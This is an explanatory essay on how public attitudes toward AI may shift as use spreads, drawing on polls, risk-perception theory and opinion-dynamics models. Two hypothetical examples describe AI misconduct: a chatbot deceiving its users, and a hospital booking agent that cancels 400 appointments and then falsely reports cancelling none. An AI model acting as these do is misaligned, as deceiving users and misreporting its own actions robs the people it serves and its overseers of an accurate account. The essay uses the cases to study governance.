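# How public attitudes toward AI may change as its use spreads, and how they may shape its governance

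## The question and the attitudes it concerns

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are what ordinary people believe and feel about AI systems, the companies that build them and the governments that regulate them. These attitudes became more important in practice after 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and many people began to use AI knowingly. AI use is still spreading, so people are forming their views while the technology changes. Those views may affect which safety rules a government can pass and keep.

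Americans have so far grown more concerned about AI as its use has spread, although familiarity might be expected to calm them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report from the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of the question in between. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults said in June 2026 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%), are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%), according to Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026).

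Yet people who use AI a lot think better of it than people who never use it. In YouGov polling from October 2026, described in Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It*, 52% of weekly users called AI's effect on society positive and 22% called it negative. Among people who never use AI, 6% called it positive and 75% negative. This need not conflict with the national trend. If people who already like AI adopt it first, users will view it more favorably than non-users even if using it changes nobody's mind. Or using AI may improve people's opinion of it while news and fear for jobs worsen everyone's. In either case, familiarity alone does not determine where opinion will go. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a Gallup scientist, told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that the direction of cause is "the biggest unanswered question" in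 Gallup's own data.

### Five attitudes and their objects

"Attitude to AI" can refer to at least five different things, and a person can have any of them without the others. Some of the confusion comes from treating them as a single quantity.

Trust is the willingness to rely on an AI system, or on those who build or regulate it, despite the risk of being let down. It has several parts. In an international survey run with Microsoft, Gallup asked only whether people trust AI to give accurate information. Diego-Rosell told Gault that people may also have safety, fairness or privacy in mind. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 39% of people in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones trust AI systems, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing what respondents thought they were trusting AI to do.

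Acceptance means tolerating a particular use of AI, whether or not a person trusts the system or uses it. It depends heavily on what the AI is used for. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final, unsupervised decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, an account of a university survey from summer 2026. But 34% would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole.

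Attachment is an emotional bond with a particular AI system, and one sign of it is distress at losing access. Standard polls barely measure it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, but these figures only measure use. People might ask a chatbot for emotional support without minding if the service closed, or badly miss one they used only for spreadsheets.

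Moral regard is the belief that an AI system's own interests count, or that it deserves respect or protection. It is different from attachment, since people can love an old car without thinking it has interests, and a philosopher might believe that AI systems have interests without ever talking to one.

Finally, opposition is the wish to slow, restrict or stop AI or the building of its infrastructure, whether or not a person acts on it. Polls can seem to show more opposition than they measure. In Pew's February survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64% for a similar question in October. Those respondents judged AI's speed but did not say what, if anything, should be done about it. A question about building measures opposition more directly. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new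 data centers in the country, according to the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Attitudes can also differ greatly depending on whether people are asked about AI itself, the people in charge of it, the companies developing it or the government regulating it. Americans were almost evenly split on AI itself in October 2026, 46% favourable to 45% unfavourable, in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). They were harsher on some of the people in charge of it. Elon Musk was viewed favourably by 36% and unfavourably by 56%, while 65% did not know who Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government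 to regulate it effectively. Confidence in the government depends partly on who governs. Between 2024 and 2026 the share without it rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. WHIO's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* suggests that this was because a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one.

People also distinguish AI's effect on themselves from its effect on society. In the poll that The Pulse of NH covers, 57% called AI bad for society, while 50% called it good for them personally. A question that makes people choose between hope and worry can miss mixed feelings. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes how Gallup tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many took "AI" to mean chatbots and left out things like search tools and smart home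 devices. When asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many would not choose, and one woman in India answered 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup replaced this question with separate ones about each feeling. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that in the finished survey of 37 countries, an average of 72% felt curious, happy or excited and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Those shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% must have felt both.

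A hypothetical payroll clerk in Ohio uses a chatbot every working day. She enjoys it and relies on it for letters, but never for tax rules. She suspects the company that makes it would sell her data if it could. She has also read that AI companies hope to build much more capable systems, perhaps too capable for anyone to control, and she would vote for a moratorium, a legal halt, on building them. Her views are consistent because they concern different things: the chatbot she uses, the company that makes it, and systems that do not exist yet. Different pollsters could correctly count her as a daily user, as favourable to AI, or as an opponent. At least part of this mix exists among real people, since 48% of daily users told the Rutgers researchers that they were worried about AI.

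### Who uses AI, and who does not

Gradual diffusion is the spread of AI use through a population over years, so that people form attitudes while deployment is still under way. In a Pew survey from February 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, 24% of American adults used chatbots daily, 25% used them less often and 51% did not use them. Among people aged 65 and over, only 23% used them. Use also varies with income. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) cites Census Bureau data from June 2025, in which household use in the previous two months ranged from about 40% for incomes under $25,000 to 77% for incomes of $150,000 or more.

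Most people who do not use chatbots do not seem to want to start. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), 60% of non-users said a major reason was that they had no interest, 54% that they worried about their personal information, 45% that they doubted the accuracy of the answers and 29% that they did not know how to use a chatbot. The survey also found that 67% thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Such intentions are poor forecasts of later use, especially if employers start to require chatbots.

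Other surveys give quite different totals, mostly because they count different things. The Rutgers researchers found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, but they asked about any past use and drew on a nonrandom online sample. Navigator Research found that 56% use AI weekly and 22% never use it. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% of adults read AI-written text but are counted as not using chatbots. Following one series over time is safer than comparing levels across pollsters. Use is becoming more frequent as well as more widespread. In polling by the research institute Epoch AI with Ipsos, the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.

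Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* puts AI adoption years ahead of the early internet and the personal computer. But use varies widely between countries. Cave reports that a median of 57% of people across Gallup's 37 countries had never tried AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Daily use was 12% in Vietnam and 23% in the United States, and higher still in Singapore, China and Israel. About half the British public uses AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

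AI capabilities can advance much faster than people's use of them. A company can give all its users a stronger model overnight, but habits and office procedures change slowly. In September 2025, 65% of American workers still used AI little or not at all in their jobs, according to Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). A voter's opinion may therefore be based on experience with a system that was current two years ago, or on no experience at all. Legislators may have to make decisions about very capable systems that much of the public knows only from the news.

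### What opinion could help or block

Alignment measures are steps meant to make AI systems act as intended and stay correctable, such as testing, monitoring, retraining and shutdown. Whether a measure would work is a technical question. Its political feasibility is the chance that a government can adopt it and keep it in force, given support or opposition from voters, organised groups and officials.

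Suppose a legislature considers a law requiring companies to submit powerful models to outside testing before release. Ordinary users would hardly notice the law, and the principle is popular. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI, including 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. The difficulty is salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote or act. A company that stands to lose months on a product launch will lobby hard, while the majority who mildly favour testing may never write to anyone about it, let alone change their votes.

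Now suppose that monitors find a popular chatbot deceiving its users, and a regulator orders the company to withdraw and retrain it. Millions of people would notice at once. Some would lose a tool they work with, some what feels like a friend, and a few might object for the chatbot's own sake. Even if the order were easy to defend in principle, the regulator could be forced to drop it within a week. We can infer little about this second case from support for the testing law, because people's attachment to the chatbot and dependence on it matter much more here.

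### Four paths for opinion

The public could grow more accepting of AI, and it could become an ordinary convenience that few people argue about. There is some weak evidence of this. Navigator Research recorded a rise in net favourability from minus 9 to plus 1 between September and October 2026, but such a fast change could quickly reverse. Acceptance could also have a downside for safety, since contented users may see less need for rules.

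Growing hostility is about as easy to imagine. The share of Americans who told the Rutgers researchers they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. A warning incident, meaning a publicly reported AI failure or alarm that comes before any larger harm, might speed up this shift. Hostile voters would make restrictions easier to pass, but those restrictions might not help with alignment, since banning a local data center, for example, doesn't make a model correctable.

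The public might instead divide into camps, by party, by age, or between users and non-users. Rules would then depend on which camp held office, and might not outlast the next election. Neither major American party has yet become the one the public clearly trusts on AI. When Navigator Research asked Americans whom they trust on the issue, 44% said neither party or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration.

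Indifference is the path that is easiest to miss in polls. People may tell pollsters their views on AI but give those views no weight when they vote, which leaves the decisions to companies, officials and the few groups that care. This political indifference differs from a lack of interest in using chatbots, since a person who has never used one may care a great deal about banning them.

More than one of these paths can occur at once. A country might accept chatbots but fight data centers, for example. Attitudes also already differ a great deal between countries. Cave reports that over 90% of people in China and Vietnam expect AI mostly to make daily life better, while only 36% of Americans see it as mostly helpful.

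### What each kind of survey can show

Telling the paths apart requires measuring change, which pollsters do in three main ways. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time. It shows how the population has changed, but not how any one person has. The overall figure can also hide opposite changes within groups. In the Rutgers series, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at about 46% from late 2024 to August 2026, while it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Even the breakdown by party doesn't show whether individual Democrats lost confidence or whether people with different views of AI changed party.

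A panel study can answer that, because it questions the same people more than once. It can also show whether people warmed to AI after they started using it or had liked it beforehand. It does not prove what caused the change: a new job might bring both a chatbot and a better mood. (Pew draws its respondents from a standing pool called the American Trends Panel, but its published trends compare shares of the population from year to year, so one should read them as cross-sections.)

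Survey experiments, in which randomly chosen respondents see different information or wording, are the best tool for finding out what causes attitudes to change. If half the sample reads about an AI failure and then supports a moratorium more often than the other half, the reading caused the difference, unless the gap is small enough to be due to chance. But these experiments usually measure the effect of a few paragraphs a few minutes later, and that effect may have worn off by election day.

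## Theories of how people come to accept or reject a technology

Researchers were studying how people respond to new technologies decades before chatbots existed. Some asked why a person starts using a product, while others asked why a whole public comes to fear a technology or becomes divided over it. They developed most of their theories from cases such as office software, farm seed and nuclear power, so the theories apply unevenly to AI.

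### Usefulness and personal use

The technology acceptance model explains a person's use of a technology by two beliefs. *Technology Acceptance Model* defines perceived usefulness as how strongly a person believes a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use as how strongly they believe using it would take no effort. These beliefs lead to an intention to use the system, which leads to use. Perceived ease of use may also affect intention indirectly, because people see a program as more useful when they can operate it.

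In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) measured how useful and how easy to use people found four programs, across two studies with 152 users. In the first study, perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with the use people reported (1 would be a perfect match), and perceived ease of use had a correlation of 0.45. In the second, the correlations with the use people predicted for themselves were 0.85 and 0.59. These higher figures probably make the theory look stronger than it is, since the same people supplied both the beliefs and the predictions. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), which Davis wrote with Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw, followed users for 14 weeks. Intentions had a correlation of 0.63 with use, so they accounted for about 40% of its variation. The effect of ease of use faded over the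 weeks, and other people's opinions had no effect on intentions.

The model's main successor, the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), gives more weight to the influence of other people. Viswanath Venkatesh and three colleagues, including Davis, published it in 2003. In UTAUT, expected performance, expected effort and social influence shape people's intention to use a technology, while practical conditions such as training and technical support affect use directly. Social influence mattered mainly where an employer required people to use the software.

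Both theories predict that AI use will spread task by task, wherever people find it helps them, and faster where employers push it. This fits Pew's finding that Americans who didn't use AI were more likely to lack interest in it than to lack the know-how to use it.

Neither theory predicts political approval, because neither accounts for how one person's use affects others. A job applicant might use a chatbot to write cover letters because every other applicant does, find it very useful, and still wish that nobody had it. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) distinguishes between using AI oneself, handing decisions to it, and judging it desirable for society. Davis's scales measure beliefs relevant to the first. Those beliefs may still matter politically, because the more useful people find a system, the harder it may be for a regulator to withdraw it.

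### Early and late adopters

The sociologist Everett Rogers described in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) how a new practice spreads through a population. A few people try it and others watch the results. Adoption speeds up as more people know someone who has adopted, then slows when few are left to persuade. Rogers divided adopters, in order of adoption, into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (16%).

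Early adopters tend to have more money and education, and can afford a failed experiment. The late majority are more sceptical, pay more attention to their peers than to experts or the media, and often adopt because going without the technology has become difficult. A late adopter of AI may therefore be someone who starts using it because their bank has closed its telephone line, and there is no reason to expect that person to share the attitudes of an enthusiast who adopted it in 2022.

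Rogers's percentages refer to the people who eventually adopt a technology, so the stage chatbots have reached in the United States depends on how many adults will ever use them. Currently, 49% of American adults do. If all adults eventually use chatbots, the early majority has almost finished adopting. If only 70% ever do, current users already make up 70% of eventual adopters, and the late majority has been joining for some time.

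If people who like AI tend to adopt it earlier, polls can show favourability falling among both users and non-users even when nobody has changed their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 21 of the first 30 to adopt AI like it, as do 12 of the next 30 and 8 of the last 40. When only the first 30 use AI, 70% of users and 29% of non-users like it. Once the next 30 have joined, the figures are 55% and 20%, but the overall share is still 41%.

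Rogers's account fits young people's attitudes less well. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans in which, as expected, older people supported AI development less and thought its problems more important to manage. By 2026, adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots and to expect AI to harm society. Early adoption clearly does not guarantee lasting enthusiasm, although these findings don't measure a reversal because the survey questions differed.

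### Dread, unfamiliarity and trust

Research on perceived risk starts with a technology's dangers. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits and concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. His method assumes that a society finds acceptable any risk it has put up with, which is doubtful. The distinction between chosen and imposed risks is still useful for AI. People choose to open a chatbot but not to be screened by one for a job, which may be one reason so few Americans would let AI make hiring decisions alone.

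In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about hazards. Their method, the psychometric paradigm, has respondents rate many hazards on qualities such as newness, controllability and the potential to kill many people at once. The ratings cluster along two dimensions, dread, which combines fear, lack of control and catastrophic potential, and unfamiliarity, which covers whether the hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered more for politics, since the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. When researchers repeated the study with Americans almost 40 years later, the ranking of risks had hardly changed, and dread had become more influential.

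No study seems to have placed AI on these two dimensions using the original scales, so any placement is partly guesswork. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, which adapts the method to AI tasks, raises the possibility that people do not see AI as a hazard. Much depends on which AI people have in mind. A homework chatbot is familiar and not very frightening, while a system that could escape human control would presumably rank high on both dimensions.

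The evidence on dread is mixed. In a King's College London survey, 41% of Britons said they were afraid of AI, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. But in a study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, described by the University of Zurich, people worried more about AI's present harms than about catastrophe, and stayed alert to those harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. In 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, Zhang and Dafoe asked about an AI failure that kills at least 10% of humanity. Respondents rated it slightly less important to manage than AI acting against its users' values, for which the example given was physical harm to people. Zhang and Dafoe attribute this to respondents discounting the catastrophe because they thought it less likely.

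The slow spread of AI should make it more familiar, at least in the products people use. It won't necessarily make people dread AI less, and developers keep replacing those products with more capable ones. A person could be comfortable with this year's chatbot and still dread its successors.

Slovic and colleagues later added a mechanism called the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their general feeling about it. People who see large benefits usually see small risks, as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes of technologies from genetic engineering to carbon capture, even though very useful technologies are often dangerous. The feeling can come before any knowledge. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, found that people readily weighed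 the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, while knowing little about it.

Perceived benefit seems to matter more than perceived risk in how people judge AI. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which the two together explained over 96% of the variation in how people valued different AI scenarios, and benefit was a much stronger predictor than risk. *Perception Gaps* similarly found that the public gave risk about half the weight of benefit. If one feeling produces both ratings, as the affect heuristic implies, these weights do not show whether advertising AI's benefits would win people over faster than making it safer.

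Trust in the people who manage a technology also affects how risky it seems. In 1993 Slovic asked students how various news items about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic offered several reasons: an accident is a definite event while years of safe operation are not, people find sources of bad news more credible, and those who distrust a company avoid the contact that might change their minds. The only item that raised trust much was a citizens' board with the power to close the plant. This finding may also apply to AI companies, which more often publish assurances than give outsiders that kind of power.

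Later work narrowed the finding. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) presented 396 people in Britain with good and bad events concerning genetically modified food. Bad events again had more effect overall, but people with firm views saw both kinds of event as support for what they already thought. Only those in the middle reacted more strongly to bad news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly raises the possibility that established trust survives new information. If the same holds for AI, its failures will turn undecided people against it first.

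It is also unclear how much trust in institutions affects people's opinions of AI itself. People who distrusted the genetically modified food and nanotechnology industries tended to see more risk in those technologies. Zhang and Dafoe expected the same for AI, but in their 2018 survey of Americans, confidence in the organisations developing AI did not predict support for developing it, perhaps because few people had yet connected the technology with its developers.

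### From an incident to a demand for regulation

The theories so far concern individuals, but Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why a society can react strongly to an event that did little physical damage and weakly to hazards that kill many people, such as smoking or indoor radon. They compared society to a radio receiver, which strengthens some signals and weakens others.

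Suppose that an AI agent managing bookings for a hospital group cancels 400 appointments one night and then reports that it cancelled none. Staff restore the appointments by noon and no patient is hurt, so the failure is technically minor. The hospital's engineers write a report, the AI company issues a statement, journalists focus on the agent's false claim, and campaign groups pass the story on. Kasperson and colleagues call each of these an amplification station, which selects part of the information it receives, interprets it and sends on a changed version.

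Four features of the information affect how much it raises public concern: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Repeated coverage can raise concern even when it is balanced, because reassurance rarely cancels alarm. If one computer scientist calls the false report a bug and another calls it deception, viewers may conclude that nobody understands the system. "The AI lied to the nurses" is a much stronger symbol than "a status field did not update", though both might describe the same fault.

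People then interpret the event using mental shortcuts, their own values, and conversations with friends, who probably share those values. Political groups may adopt the story for their own purposes. The most important factor is what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value, which is what the event seems to reveal about future danger. A train crash can kill many people with little political effect because people understand trains, while a small accident in a poorly understood system suggests that worse is coming. Finally, the technology or company can acquire a stigma, so that people avoid it without considering the details.

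These reactions lead patients to ask for human booking clerks, insurers to raise their prices, and legislators who have received angry letters to propose compulsory testing of medical AI. They can also hurt firms that had nothing to do with the failure. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French rivals were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by over 25%. A careless AI company could similarly hurt a careful competitor, which gives careful companies a reason to support rules for the whole industry.

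Public demand for action doesn't always make people safer. After the Three Mile Island accident, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues note that shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. A public frightened by the booking agent might likewise get a ban on AI in hospitals when better monitoring would have done more for safety.

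The framework is weak as a forecasting tool because it includes so many stations and feedbacks that it can describe almost any outcome afterwards. Kasperson and colleagues left open whether it would ever predict particular controversies. Its most useful claim for AI is that the political effect of a warning incident depends less on the number of victims than on what people think the incident reveals.

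### Information that divides people

Cultural cognition is the tendency of people to fit their beliefs about a risk to their values. It can help explain why the public divides over a technology, whereas amplification and the asymmetry of trust can suggest a public that moves in one direction. People with individualist values dislike restraints on markets, so they tend to dismiss technological dangers that would justify such restraints. People with egalitarian values often distrust industry and are more ready to believe that its products are harmful. Those who favour hierarchy usually side with the individualists on such risks, while communitarians, who put the group's needs first, usually side with the egalitarians.

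*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey experiment that tested this with 1,862 Americans in December 2006. Nanotechnology suited the test because over 80% of them had heard little or nothing about it. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better medical treatments, and one on possible dangers, such as harm from inhaling particles. Everyone then judged whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, on a four-point scale where higher scores favoured benefits.

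The average hardly changed, at 2.66 without the paragraphs and 2.65 with them. Beneath it, people had moved apart:

| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Without the information, the two groups did not differ significantly. With it, they differed by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, a modest gap in the direction the theory predicts. The informed sample was small, averaging fewer than 90 people for each of the four combinations of values, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a predicted difference significant. The experiment shows that balanced information can divide people, but it is weak evidence of how much.

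A second result bears directly on AI because it concerns the "familiarity hypothesis", the idea that support for a technology grows with awareness of it. The published article, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), reported no support for the hypothesis. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits greater than its risks, against 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which knowledge of nanotechnology can hardly explain, and individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology in the first place. Among people new to the subject, the balanced paragraphs produced no net shift towards approval. Dan Kahan, the article's lead author, said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that cause and effect had been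 confused in the polls.

Readers could make the same mistake when interpreting the large gap in opinion between people who use AI weekly and people who never use it. But reading two paragraphs is a poor substitute for using a chatbot for months, so the experiment doesn't show whether direct experience changes minds.

It is less clear how people's values would shape their views of AI. The nanotechnology results suggest that conservatives should be less worried about it. But a 2021 paper is titled *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, and in late 2024 Republicans in the Rutgers series had less confidence in AI than Democrats. By August 2026, Republicans had more confidence than Democrats. Deep values do not reverse in two years, so people were probably responding to cues about which political side AI is associated with.

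Outside the United States, people's values seem only loosely related to their views on AI. Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and grouped respondents by their values, without using their views on AI. The share who judged AI good for humanity ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable of the 11 groups to 62.2% in the most favourable, and most of the disagreement was within groups. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable view. Party competition could still tie views on AI to people's identities, but it apparently has not yet done so in most of these countries.

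### Which paths the theories predict

If the acceptance models and Rogers were sufficient guides, one would expect quiet acceptance as AI became useful and then ordinary. The psychometric work partly supports this, since familiar and voluntary risks alarm people less, but it predicts hostility where AI is imposed on people or seems able to cause a catastrophe. Amplification and the asymmetry of trust also point to hostility, especially after a warning incident. Cultural cognition predicts that people will divide into camps. Indifference gets the least attention, although Kasperson and colleagues' examples of neglected dangers show that a society can ignore a serious risk for decades if the risk is familiar and undramatic.

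The theories disagree most clearly about what happens as people learn more about a technology. If unfamiliarity is a main source of fear, experience should calm most people, whatever their politics, but if people filter what they learn through their values, experience should make their attitudes diverge. A panel study that followed non-users as they took up AI could distinguish between these predictions if it measured their values beforehand.

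The theories also disagree about how incidents affect attitudes. If Slovic is right, a serious AI failure would lower trust generally, and later good conduct would repair it slowly. Poortinga and Pidgeon's results imply that committed supporters and opponents would each see the failure as confirming their views, and only undecided people would change their minds. In that case, an incident that comes while most people are undecided could create a majority for strict rules, whereas the same incident ten years later, when most have taken sides, might only strengthen the views they already hold.

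## Mathematical models of how opinions spread

A mathematical model of opinion starts with a rule for how people influence one another, which researchers use to calculate what happens when a whole population follows it. These models are more exact than the theories in the previous section, which mostly describe an influence without quantifying it, but the models also simplify drastically. In many of them, a person's opinion is a single number that changes in rounds as the person hears from others. In the examples below, 0 means wanting AI banned and 1 means welcoming it without reservation.

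### Averaging until everyone agrees

In the simplest model, people keep replacing their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including their own. It usually carries the name of Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974, although Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, trace an early version to 1956. The update rule is

$$x_i(t+1) = a_{i1}x_1(t) + a_{i2}x_2(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)$$

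where $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$ and $a_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Anna starts at 0.8 and Ben at 0.2. In each round, Anna gives three-quarters of the weight to her own current view and a quarter to Ben's, while Ben weights the two equally. After one round they are at 0.65 and 0.5, and after two rounds at about 0.61 and 0.58. Their views converge on 0.6, which is closer to where Anna started because she gives Ben's view less weight than he gives hers.

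Larger groups also approach one opinion if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through other people, and everyone keeps some weight on their own current view. Consensus can fail if some people cannot influence others, even indirectly. For example, if two pairs of people listen only within their pair, each pair agrees on its own answer, and the two answers generally differ.

The consensus can lie anywhere between the most extreme starting opinions, so the model itself does not imply either acceptance of AI or hostility to it. Because it predicts consensus, the model also fits badly with a country that splits 46% to 45% on AI. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that a very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, and he asked what one would have to assume to get a divided community.

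People might stop listening to others as they grow set in their views. Hegselmann and Krause work through a case in which one person never changes his mind and another gives his opinion less weight each round. If the weights fall slowly (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on), she eventually comes to agree with him completely. If they fall faster (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on), she moves only halfway to his view. Becoming set in one's views therefore prevents full agreement only if it happens faster than persuasion, and nobody knows which is faster for attitudes toward AI.

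### Stubborn starting views

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen made disagreement last by letting people's original opinions keep pulling on them:

$$x_i(t+1) = g_i x_i(0) + (1-g_i)\left[a_{i1}x_1(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t)\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is person $i$'s stubbornness, from 0 (the DeGroot model) to 1 (never moves).

Anna and Ben start again at 0.8 and 0.2, but each now gives half the weight to the other's current view and half to their own starting view. After one round both are at 0.5, and their agreement could look lasting. But their starting views then move them apart to 0.65 and 0.35, and the next round brings them closer again, to about 0.58 and 0.43. They settle at 0.6 and 0.4, where another round changes neither view: half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4 is 0.6, and half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6 is 0.4. The gap between them stays at 0.2, down from 0.6 at the start.

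Hegselmann and Krause give an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people's opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The person who started at 75 was completely stubborn and drew the others closer. In general, if enough influence flows through the group, it reaches consensus only if all members who are at all stubborn started with the same opinion.

This model has better empirical support than most. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) build on it in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* and cite experiments with human subjects and real-world data that support it. It implies that first impressions of AI have a lasting effect. A person who first heard of chatbots through a story about cheating students would keep some of that suspicion after years of pleasant use. But the model holds people's starting views fixed, which is questionable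 when the technology keeps changing. Someone who made up their mind about a chatbot in 2023 might see an AI agent that can spend money as a new subject and form a new opinion of it.

### Listening only to similar people

Bounded confidence models assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own, which divides them into separate camps. Two groups of researchers independently presented such models in 2000 (Lorenz, 2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*). In the version by Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, people meet in random pairs. In a simple form of the rule, given in Goethe University Frankfurt's *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence*, both people move to the midpoint if their opinions are close enough, and otherwise neither moves. With a maximum difference of 0.2, people at 0.5 and 0.6 would both move to 0.55, while people at 0.5 and 0.8 would keep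 their opinions.

In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone updates at once. Each person takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \text{average of every } x_j(t) \text{ for which } |x_i(t) - x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon$$

For example, six people might start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2. Everyone can hear their immediate neighbours, so an unbroken chain links the two ends. The people at the ends hear only from more moderate people, so they move inward first. After four rounds the opinions are about 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.77. The middle two can still hear each other, but each now also hears two people on their own side. In the next round they therefore move to 0.38 and 0.62, too far apart to hear each other. The group ends in two camps of three, at about 0.33 and 0.67.

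Once a split opens in this model, it never closes. The number of camps depends mainly on how tolerant people are. Hegselmann and Krause started with 625 random opinions and ran the rule until nothing changed. With the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. At 0.15 there were two camps, and at 0.25 everyone agreed.

In another version of the model, people considered opinions further from their own in one direction than in the other. The final average opinion moved in the favoured direction, and it moved a long way when people listened only a little in the other. If people take alarming opinions about AI more seriously than reassuring ones, much as bad news affects trust more than good news does, conversation could gradually make the public more worried without any new incident.

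The two camps end up more moderate than the people who started at the extremes. Every model so far shares this weakness, because people who only average their opinions can't become more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. The models can therefore represent a public that divides over AI, but not one that radicalises.

### Joining in once enough others have

Attitudes often matter politically only when people act on them. Someone may dislike a proposed data center for years without doing anything, then join a protest because the neighbours are going. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. If $F(r)$ is the share of people whose threshold is $r$ or less, and a share $r(t)$ has joined so far, then

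$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The process stops when the share that has joined is exactly the share willing to join at that level.

In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first protester. The two crowds hold almost identical views, but a newspaper would report a mass movement in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second.

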